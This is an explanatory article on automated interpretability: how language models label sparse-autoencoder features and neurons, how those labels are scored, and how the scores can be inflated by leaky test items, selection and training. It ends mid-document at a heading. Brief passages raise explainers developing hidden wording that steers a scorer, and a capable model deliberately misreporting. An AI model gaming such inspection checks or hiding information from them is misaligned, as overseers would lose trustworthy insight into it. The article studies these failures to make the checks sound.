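# Automated explanations of neural network internals: how to verify them and how the checks can be gamed

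## What an automated explanation claims, and what it means to check it

Automated interpretability uses AI systems to explain what goes on inside other AI systems. Developers design how a neural network learns but not what it learns, so nobody starts with a description of how the trained network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained networks, have to reconstruct one. Since 2023, they have used language models to write much of the description. A program selects part of a network, a language model describes in a phrase what that part does, and another program grades the phrase. With millions of phrases, people can read only a sample, so they rely on the grades. A grade can rise without the phrase becoming more accurate.

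### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers it receives. An activation is the set of numbers a network computes at one place while processing an input. A neuron is a single unit within a layer and computes one of those numbers.

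Explaining a network neuron by neuron mostly works poorly, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A direction is a fixed pattern of ups and downs across the list of numbers that makes up an activation. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, and it is active to the degree that the current activation contains its pattern.

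Suppose a hypothetical feature is active on "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Toulouse" and on little else, and is labelled "mentions of French cities". Anthropic found similar features in one of its Claude models for cities such as San Francisco, active on the city's name in many languages and on images of it.

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature $i$, never below zero, and then adds the features up:

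$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Training brings the sum $\hat{x}$ closer to the true activation $x$ and penalizes the strengths, so that most of them are exactly zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% may lie outside every feature, where no feature label can explain it.

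Features also affect one another. When the model completes "Lyon is a city in", the French-city feature might strengthen a later feature for France, making "France" more likely to be the next token. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is claimed to carry out a particular task, such as completing this sentence.

### Who writes the explanations and who grades them

Modern SAEs usually yield between a hundred thousand and ten million features per model, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026). In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the features were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. A person who spent five minutes on each of the remaining features would need nearly 500 working years. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) puts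 the cost at $0.006 per feature for a procedure that revises each explanation four times with a small commercial model. At that price, explaining the remaining features would cost about $70,000.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the division of labour into three roles that nearly all later work uses. OpenAI also released GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2.

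The subject model is the model whose internals need explaining. It processes a large body of text while a program records how active each feature is on each token. The program then gives the explainer, usually a language model, the passages on which one feature was most active. In the instructions printed in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), markers enclose the important words, a number gives the importance of each, and the explainer must produce one short description without listing alternatives. The scorer then receives the description together with passages that the explainer never saw. It predicts where the feature is active or, in simulation scoring, how strongly. The score is the agreement between these predictions and the record. If the score is low, the explainer can be asked to try again.

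The scorer receives only the explanation and the test passages, not the activations. This design is appealing because if the predictions are correct, the information ought to have come from the explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a further stage, in which researchers combine the scores of many features into one score for a whole method. They then use scores meant for grading labels to rank methods as well.

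### Four claims that one label can make

"Mentions of French cities" is a short label, and people read quite different claims into it.

The most modest claim is that the feature is active on French cities and inactive otherwise. Two kinds of passage would refute it: those with a French city and no activation, and those with activation and no French city. Both occur in practice. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the first with a feature for words beginning with "e" that is inactive on "elephant", because "elephant" has a feature of its own. The French-city feature could miss Paris in the same way, if Paris had its own feature. The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the second. It is named after the Golden Gate Bridge, but according to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the time that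 it is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the report by Templeton and colleagues that the strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. The name fits the strongest activations, which are the ones explainers usually see.

An explanation can also be read more boldly, as a claim about what the feature causes. Researchers test this with an intervention, changing an activation or component and observing what happens to the output. Suppose a researcher sets the French-city feature to zero while the model completes "Lyon is a city in", and "France" remains just as likely. That is strong but not conclusive evidence against the claim that the model uses this feature to place the city, because other components sometimes take over the work of a missing one. It would also count against the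 claim if raising the feature in a passage about gardening produced no trace of France. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested neuron labels written by GPT-4 in this causal sense and found little or no causal support for even the most confident ones.

Other claims describe how parts combine into a computation. For example, the French-city feature feeds the feature for France, which feeds the output. Such an account fails if the model loses the ability when only the proposed circuit is left running, or keeps it when the circuit is removed. It also fails if one of the proposed links carries no signal. Even if a circuit passes all these tests, another explanation may be better. Barez and colleagues describe how one team explained the algorithm that small networks learn for group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic), a second team found the explanation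 incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete.

The most ambitious explanations concern why an ability appeared, either during training or as models grew. Someone might propose that the subject model became able to name the country a town is in because features for the cities of each country formed halfway through training. Saved copies of the model from earlier in training would refute this if they could already do the task without the features. A second training run would also refute it if researchers kept the features from forming and the ability still appeared at the same point. Comparisons across scale are harder to interpret because a large model that has both the features and the ability may differ from a small model that has neither in many other ways.

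Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A label can perfectly predict when a feature is active even if the feature has no effect on the output, and finding a working circuit in a finished model does not show what caused the circuit to form.

### Plausible, predictive and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it seems right to someone who compares it with a few examples. This is a very low bar. Sharkey and colleagues point out that strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for arbitrarily chosen directions. An explanation is predictive if a scorer can use it to predict activations on new text. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the subject model computes, whether or not it sounds plausible.

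An explanation can predict a feature's activity well and still be false. Suppose the French-city feature is actually active on capitalised words that look French. In a collection of travel writing, most such words are the names of French cities. The feature is active on "Bordeaux" and "Marseille" and inactive on "Hamburg" and "Leeds", as the label predicts, so the score is excellent. But the feature is also active on "Baton Rouge" and "Des Moines", and inactive on "Nice", "Nancy" and "Tours", which look like English words. Unless the test passages include places like these, the score can't distinguish the two explanations. The difference would matter to anyone who switched the feature off to remove the model's knowledge of French geography, because the model might still answer questions about Nice.

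A label can also be predictive without being faithful if the model doesn't use the feature. For example, the feature might track French cities exactly, regardless of spelling, while having no effect on later layers. Sharkey and colleagues describe this problem for probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept from an activation. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. In the French cities example, the label is faithful as a claim about when the feature is active, but not as a claim about what the model does with it. So it makes little sense to call an explanation faithful without saying which claim is at issue.

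A faithful explanation may also sound odd. A small network trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) turned out to use a method based on Fourier transforms, where researchers might have expected something like carrying digits. An explanation can also be true but uninformative. McCann found that human experts had given 101 of the 722 features in one collection the same label, "plural nouns". The label may be right for all 101, but it doesn't distinguish one from another.

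### How a score loses its meaning

For most features, nobody knows the true explanation, so a score has to serve as a proxy for faithfulness. Such proxies are subject to Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). Gaming a check means raising the score without making the explanation more faithful. With automated explanations, this happens in three main ways.

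Test items can leak the answer. If the program cuts every positive passage so that the French city falls in the middle, a scorer can do well by looking at the middle word and ignoring the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) documents a public set of test items on which a rule about this simple beat the language models used as scorers. Such a test is broken even if nobody optimizes for it, but optimizing for it makes things worse because explainers and methods then compete on a score that barely depends on their explanations.

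A score also becomes less reliable when people use it to select explanations or train the explainer. Suppose an explainer drafts ten labels for a feature and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If the labels are equally good and their scores differ only through random measurement error, the winning score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error. McCann argues that this kind of selection also favours generic descriptions, true of a whole family of features, over specific ones. Training also changes the explainer itself, pushing it towards whatever raises the score. That can include wording that helps the scorer but means nothing to a human reader, a possibility that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) discuss in *Automated Interpretability* as steganography, or hidden writing. The concern is greatest for natural language autoencoders, in which one model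 turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation.

The third route is to change the subject model. A developer who wants a more transparent model might add an interpretability score to its training objective, or repeatedly choose the version whose explanations score best. Training could then raise the score by making the French-city feature respond only to French cities, while the model comes to answer geography questions using directions that no SAE has picked out. Better test items would not help, because the label would accurately describe a feature that no longer does much. Barez and colleagues warn that feedback loops could saturate interpretability metrics with no gain in understanding, and that models could become harder to inspect as inspection methods improve. They have not yet measured either effect.

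All three routes can occur without any person or model intending them. A careless rule for cropping passages is enough for the first, picking the highest of several noisy scores for the second, and ordinary training for the third. Barez and colleagues list deliberate misreporting by a capable model as a further possibility. A person checking an explanation doesn't need to determine motive. If the score stays high after they replace the explanation with one for an unrelated feature, the score was not measuring the explanation.

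## Scoring a description of a neuron or feature

A label means, at minimum, that a neuron or feature is active on certain text and inactive elsewhere, and most automatic scores test only this. The scores differ in what the scorer has to predict, which passages it sees, and how a program converts its correct and incorrect predictions into one number, and any of these choices can let a bad label score well.

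### Explain, simulate, compare

OpenAI's 2023 method handles one neuron at a time. The subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the scorer. Atkinson and Feucht describe a program that runs the subject model on 50,000 excerpts and picks out the 20 on which the neuron is most active. The explainer writes a label from these excerpts and their activations, and the scorer uses the label to predict how active the neuron is on every token of the test excerpts. This is called simulation scoring because the scorer in effect simulates the neuron.

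The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated and true activations. If $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ the simulated one and $n$ the number of tokens, then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(s_i-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

where $\mu$ stands for a mean and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation. A token raises the score if both values are above average or both are below. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The scorer has to get the pattern right but not the absolute size, because the formula removes the units.

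Most labels scored poorly. Of 307,200 neurons, OpenAI found more than 1,000 with a label scoring at least 0.8, and described most of those neurons as not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. GPT-4's labels were worse than the ones people wrote. Scores rose with a larger explainer model and fell sharply with a larger subject model. They also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them.

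OpenAI acknowledged that these labels have limits. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, and then no short label will be right. The labels describe correlations in a particular body of text, so even a high-scoring one could fail on other kinds of text. They also don't describe how the neuron affects the rest of the network. The same label would fit a neuron that is active on full stops whether it helps the model predict a capital letter or keep count of sentences.

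### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, therefore proposed treating a label as a classifier that separates passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces two scores of this kind that are now widely used.

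In detection, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled passages, and answers one or zero for each, according to whether it expects the feature to be active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. A natural way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on active cases with the success rate on inactive ones:

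$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ and $FN$ count the active cases that the scorer got right and wrong, and $TN$ and $FP$ do the same for inactive cases. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. EleutherAI's main tests used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, so balanced accuracy was the same as ordinary accuracy.

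Detection and fuzzing cost less than simulation because the scorer gives one digit per passage instead of a number for each token. For 100 passages, detection needs about 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens, while simulation one token at a time needs about 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $18,700 by simulation. A faster form of simulation costs $3,600, but it requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, and companies selling access to the best closed models did not offer those probabilities.

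Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A label that names the right word but ignores the context can do well on fuzzing, where the marks already point at the word, and worse on detection if the word is common. EleutherAI also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. The raters chose between four options, from "not related to the text" to a label that describes the activations, but none was for a label that covers too much, so the correlations are weaker support for the scores than they look.

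### How the choice of passages hides an error

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it fits most of the text where the feature is active, but low precision because the feature is inactive on much of the text it fits. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall.

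Whether a score exposes these errors depends on the test passages. Suppose the French-city feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, exactly those that mention a French city, and another 900 passages mention some other European city. The label "European cities" is too broad. The label "Lyon and Marseille" is too narrow because it fits only 40 of the 100 activating passages, although these include all the strongest activations. Assume that the scorer applies both labels perfectly, so any error comes from the label.

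The first test uses the ten passages with the strongest activity and ten random ones. Both labels fit all ten of the strongest passages. There is about a 90% chance that none of the random passages mentions a European city, in which case both labels get full marks. The second test uses 10,000 random passages, of which about 10 mention a French city and 90 another European city. For the correlation, activity counts as one or zero.

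| Invented example | "European cities" | "Lyon and Marseille" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest and ten random: balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten strongest and ten random: correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 random: accuracy | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 random: balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 random: precision | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 random: recall | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 random: correlation | 0.31 | 0.63 |

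Testing only on the strongest passages doesn't reveal the narrow label's error, because the passages that label misses are all weaker. The passages that would expose the broad label's error are rare, so a handful of random passages doesn't reveal it. Even the large random sample needs the right metric. The broad label is wrong about nine-tenths of the passages it picks out, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.995 because 90 false alarms are few compared with 9,900 correct rejections. A random sample of only 100 passages would be useless because it would usually contain no French city.

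It is better to choose the passages deliberately, taking activating passages from the whole range of activation strengths and including some inactive passages that resemble them. If the inactive passages were all about places like Hamburg and Leeds, the balanced accuracy of the explanation "European cities" would fall to 0.5. EleutherAI's team suggested taking such inactive passages from features with similar directions.

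The excerpts the explainer reads matter as much as the ones the scorer reads. For one feature, EleutherAI's explainer saw only the strongest examples and wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A wider sample doesn't always help. For a feature about food, often leftovers, the strongest examples led to a clear label that scored 0.89 on detection, while random activating examples led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

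Different datasets can also lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature, a finding that *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) credits to a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Researchers should therefore record which dataset a description came from and test it on text from a different source.

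### Which metrics notice a label that is half right

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used the two kinds of error to test metrics. Both tests start from a correct label, written as a list of 1s and 0s over the test inputs. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged label a lower score. To pass, a metric had to lower the score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. It had to do this both on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match their label perfectly.

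Five of the 18 metrics passed clearly:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that are both active and labelled by the number that are either
- the area under the precision-recall curve

Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. Precision fell for only 46% of real units in the missing-labels test. Plain accuracy failed both tests. Balanced accuracy passed the missing-labels test but fell for only 54% of real units in the extra-labels test. This is a problem for detection scores that use random inactive passages.

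OpenAI's top-and-random score also failed, though its formula, correlation, is one of the five. Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of real units when inputs were drawn uniformly, but for only 60% when half the inputs came from the most strongly activating 0.2%. Drawing so many strongly activating inputs makes the score behave like recall.

Most of the failures occur because the features are rarely active. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled active causes false alarms on a share $p/(1-p)$ of the inactive inputs, which lowers a perfect balanced accuracy by half that share. For a feature active on one input in a thousand, the drop is about 0.0005, too small to count as a drop in the test. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the feature is. On simulated units that were active on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except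 recall passed the extra-labels test, but SAE features are usually far rarer than that.

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient, noting that cosine similarity passes them even though it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. They therefore also compared the metrics on units whose correct label is known, such as the final neurons of an image classifier. They scored how reliably each metric ranks correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is guessing. Correlation averaged 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

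Human checks often have the same weakness. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most of them test only whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall alone. Its crowdsourced comparison on vision models scored labels by correlation instead. It found that recent explainers built on language models did no better than simpler methods, partly because they focused on the most strongly activating inputs and produced labels that were too specific.

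### Writing the test text from the label

When the relevant text is rare, a language model can write it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for five sentences that should activate a feature, according to its label, and five that should not. They counted the label as faithful if the average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient, because the label "European cities" would pass for a feature that responds only to Lyon if just one of the first five sentences mentioned Lyon.

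Scoring on generated text also favours narrow labels. If the French-city feature were labelled "Lyon and Marseille", every sentence generated from that label would activate it, and none would mention Toulouse. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that scoring on generated text alone restricts researchers to metrics that fail the missing-labels test. Researchers also have to look for activations in ordinary text and check whether the label covers them.

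*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited OpenAI's labels for both precision and recall. It sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6%) whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. In a manual check, they found over 95% of the test sentences valid and discarded the rest.

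Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so OpenAI's labels carried information. But one neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday", and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across these 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's own score was −0.1. A weak correlation is expected when every label scores between 0.8 and 1, but it means that a higher score within this top group was no reason to trust a label more.

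The team also explained how a poor label can score well. OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring can detect the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%. Otherwise the label can get a perfect score even though its precision is one half.

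Some labels are too vague for any score to show whether they are correct. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contain the phrase "related to". The label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and its score depends on which reading the scorer uses.

### Testing whether the label describes an effect

All the scores so far leave the subject model's output out of account. OpenAI had a score that did not, ablation scoring, in which the neuron's simulated activations replace the real ones while the subject model runs. In Atkinson and Feucht's account the formula is

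$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\;m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\;m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal next-token prediction on text $x$, and $D$ measures how different two predictions are (the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over tokens). The neuron $n$ is set to its simulated activations in the numerator and to its average activation in the denominator. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average activation. OpenAI found that the method took a lot of compute and mostly used correlation as a proxy. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the label predicts the activations well enough to replace them. The neuron's effect might still have nothing to do with the concept in the label.

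The audit of OpenAI's labels tested the effect more directly by swapping activations between two inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the activation of a neuron labeled "years", and substitute it for that neuron's activation in the 2023 run. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers built two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. They intervened on increasingly large groups of neurons, starting with those with the highest-scoring labels for the concept.

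Except on numbers, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. The neurons of a whole layer did have strong effects, especially in the first layer, and choosing the neurons whose activity best matched the relevant words worked far better than using the labels. The labels were therefore a poor guide to effects that did exist. Changing one neuron was not enough in any task the audit tested, which is evidence against treating single neurons as the unit to explain, as well as against the labels.

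SAE features gave later researchers a better unit, and a simpler experiment called steering. They hold a feature at a high value while the model writes, and ask whether the text shows the labelled concept. EleutherAI's intervention score measures how much more likely the label $z$ looks to a scorer after it reads the steered text instead of normal text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid \text{steered text})-\log p(z\mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

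Steering hard enough can make a model repeat one word, which is very easy to describe, so the comparison is fair only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also controlled the strength, but used a multiple-choice test. A judge model was given the label and three sets of text, one from steering the labelled feature and two from steering random other features, and had to pick the set that matched the label.

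Labels written from activating text usually did worse on this test than labels written from a feature's effects. One way to find the effects is to amplify the feature and list the tokens that become more likely. Another, which takes less compute, is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into words. Labels written from effects usually did worse at describing what activates a feature. The gaps were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points, and combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best labels. In one case, a feature was active on sentences about business competition, and its effect was to promote the concept of war. Together, these two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

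EleutherAI found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. One feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Across the features tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. A low activity score may therefore mean that researchers should have described the feature's effect on the model's output instead of the text that activates it. Even a high activity score is little evidence that a description predicts the effects of steering.

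### Four scores for one label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each label four ways, so that a failure also gives a clue to its cause:

- *Clarity* compares activations on text that a language model writes from the label with activations on random natural text. The measure is $|2A-1|$, where $A$ is the probability that a written passage activates the feature more than a random one.
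- *Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural passages, after a language model has rated whether each one contains the concept.
- *Purity* asks whether the strong activations are reserved for the concept. It is the average precision over all possible thresholds for calling the feature active.
- *Faithfulness*, here the name of a particular score, measures how far steering can increase the share of outputs that contain the concept.

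If $R_0$ is the share of outputs containing the concept with the feature set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share that any steering strength achieves, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the natural passages that strongly activated the feature contained the word "belt", but it scored low on clarity because a language model asked to write about belts writes about clothing instead of using the expression.

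Puri and colleagues also looked at published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness. They were worse than average on purity, which means simulation had given high scores to labels for neurons that also respond strongly to other things.

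The faithfulness scores were low throughout. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they averaged about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features, while clarity scores averaged about 0.67 and 0.57. Part of the gap may come from the faithfulness measure, which misses features that suppress a concept and doesn't check whether the steered text still makes sense. Still, the low scores agree with the swapping and steering experiments.

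### Which score answers which question

The choice of score depends on how the label will be used. Any of these scores is valid only if the scorer used the label and the test items did not reveal the answer.

| Question | Suitable score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label worth a closer look? | Detection or fuzzing, with activating passages of all strengths | Labels that are too broad, if the inactive passages are random |
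| On which tokens, and how strongly, is the feature active? | Simulation with correlation, on a large uniform sample | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
| Is the label too broad? | Precision, on text written from the label or on similar but inactive passages | Activity that the label leaves out |
| Is the label too narrow? | Recall, on activating passages of all strengths | Text that fits the label but leaves the feature inactive |
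| Will steering the feature produce the concept? | Intervention score or FADE's faithfulness | Features that suppress a concept |
| Does the model use this neuron or feature for a given task? | Swapping its activation between two inputs | Work that many components share |

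## Running controls that only a real explanation should beat

A score of 0.84 for the label "mentions of French cities" is hard to interpret on its own. The scorer may have used the label, or it may have guessed the answers from the test passages alone. The label may also describe a pattern in the text that any network, trained or not, would pass along. Researchers can separate these possibilities by scoring again with a wrong label, with no label, or with an untrained version of the subject model. Each is a control, a comparison case that should score low if the check is sound.

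### Giving a feature the wrong label

The easiest control is to shuffle the explanations. Each feature gets another feature's label, so the French-city feature might be labeled "terms from organic chemistry", and the same scorer then repeats the test on the same items. Chen ran this control on 50 features of GPT-2 small, using Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. In detection, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones, which is about what guessing would give. In simulation on 400 of OpenAI's neurons, shuffling reduced its average correlation from 0.197 to 0.017.

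A randomly swapped label is sometimes correct by chance. In McCann's collection, where 101 of 722 features share the label "plural nouns", a random swap would give a plural-noun feature the same label about 14% of the time. A random swap is also easy to beat, since almost any label about places would score higher than "organic chemistry" on the French-city feature. Swapping in the label of a feature for German cities is a harder test, because it shows whether a precise label scores higher than a loose one.

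Shuffling can also exaggerate how much a scorer needs the explanation, because a wrong explanation misleads it. Chen trained a small model to predict a feature's activation from an explanation and a passage where the feature is active. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on features it had not seen in training. With shuffled explanations it kept only 31% of that score, which suggests that it depends heavily on them. But the same kind of model, trained without explanations, reached 0.438, or 83% of the full score, so most of the information was in the passages.

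### Rules that never use the label

An explanation-free rule answers test items using only the way a program built them, such as where it cut the passage or which tokens it marked, and ignores the label and the meaning of the text. Chen tried such rules on fuzzing runs, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The runs came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The sample covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 runs, nearly all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

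A typical run has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones, each 17 tokens long. The program cut the active passages around the point of strongest activity, so in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, exactly in the centre. For the French-city feature, counting each word as a token, an active item might look like this:

> we left the hotel at dawn and reached «Marseille» in time for lunch at the old port

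An inactive item might look like this:

> the «committee» will publish its «final» report on housing costs «before» the end «of» the summer break

A scorer working as intended checks whether "Marseille" is a French city and whether "committee", "final", "before" and "of" are. A much simpler rule would be to answer yes whenever the ninth word is marked. This rule gets both items right, because "Marseille" is marked and "housing" is not, and it would still get them right if the label were "terms from organic chemistry". Inactive passages almost never have a mark in the centre because the program restarted its random number generator before placing each set of marks, so it kept choosing the same off-centre positions.

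Over the 1,001 runs, this rule reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. The lower score doesn't mean the language models did badly, because a scorer that honestly applies an imperfect label loses points wherever the label is wrong, and the rule doesn't use a label. A rule that only counted marks also reached 0.969, because inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9.

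The first figure is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the scoring program's code and had to infer which version had run. The main uncertainty is where the marks fell in the inactive passages. If they fell at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, too close to half to count as a clear win. This uncertainty doesn't affect the counting rule, which doesn't depend on the marks' positions.

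### How much a cue can be worth

There is a limit to what any rule based only on the marks can score. Take any yes-or-no question about the marks, such as whether the centre token has one, and compare how often the answer is yes for active and for inactive passages. The largest gap that any such question can produce is called the total variation distance, or TV. It limits balanced accuracy (BA) as follows:

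$$\text{BA}\le\frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

Suppose the centre token has a mark in 90% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones, and the marks don't otherwise differ between the two groups. TV is then 0.8, and no rule based only on marks can score above 0.9. The centre rule reaches this limit because it classifies 90% of each group correctly. If the marks followed the same pattern in both groups, TV would be zero and every such rule would score 0.5. The formula can also be used to bound TV from a score. A score of 0.979 on the rebuilt marks means that TV is at least 0.958, so the marks alone almost separate the two groups.

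A possible fix is therefore to give each inactive passage the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen active one. Chen worked out this fix mathematically but did not build test items with it.

Removing one cue can leave another. Newer Neuronpedia runs on the model Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. A rule that counts marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, although this result comes from only 27 runs and 12 features. EleutherAI's current scoring program, delphi, marks the same position in every inactive passage by default. Chen also found that delphi showed the explainer 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature, so an explainer could do well by describing passages it had already seen.

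### A cue in the order of the passages

OpenAI's simulation data contain a different cue, because the published files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Chen tested a rule that predicts an activation of 1 on every token of those five passages and 0 everywhere else. Over 400 neurons, the rule's average correlation with the true activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

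GPT-4 can't have used this cue because it never saw the order of the passages, and Chen devised the rule after looking at the data. But the rule contains no information about which word a neuron responds to, so a correlation of about 0.2 on these data isn't evidence that a label identifies the word.

To find out where a score comes from, researchers can split the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-A)(1-P)}\;r_w + \sqrt{AP}\;r_b$$

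Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $A$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and $P$ is the same share for the predictions. The first term increases when the predictions pick the right tokens within a passage, and the second increases when they pick the right passages. Jev scored 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from the second term, so Jev was mostly better at recognising active passages rather than at locating the activity inside them.

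### Whether the scorers used the cues

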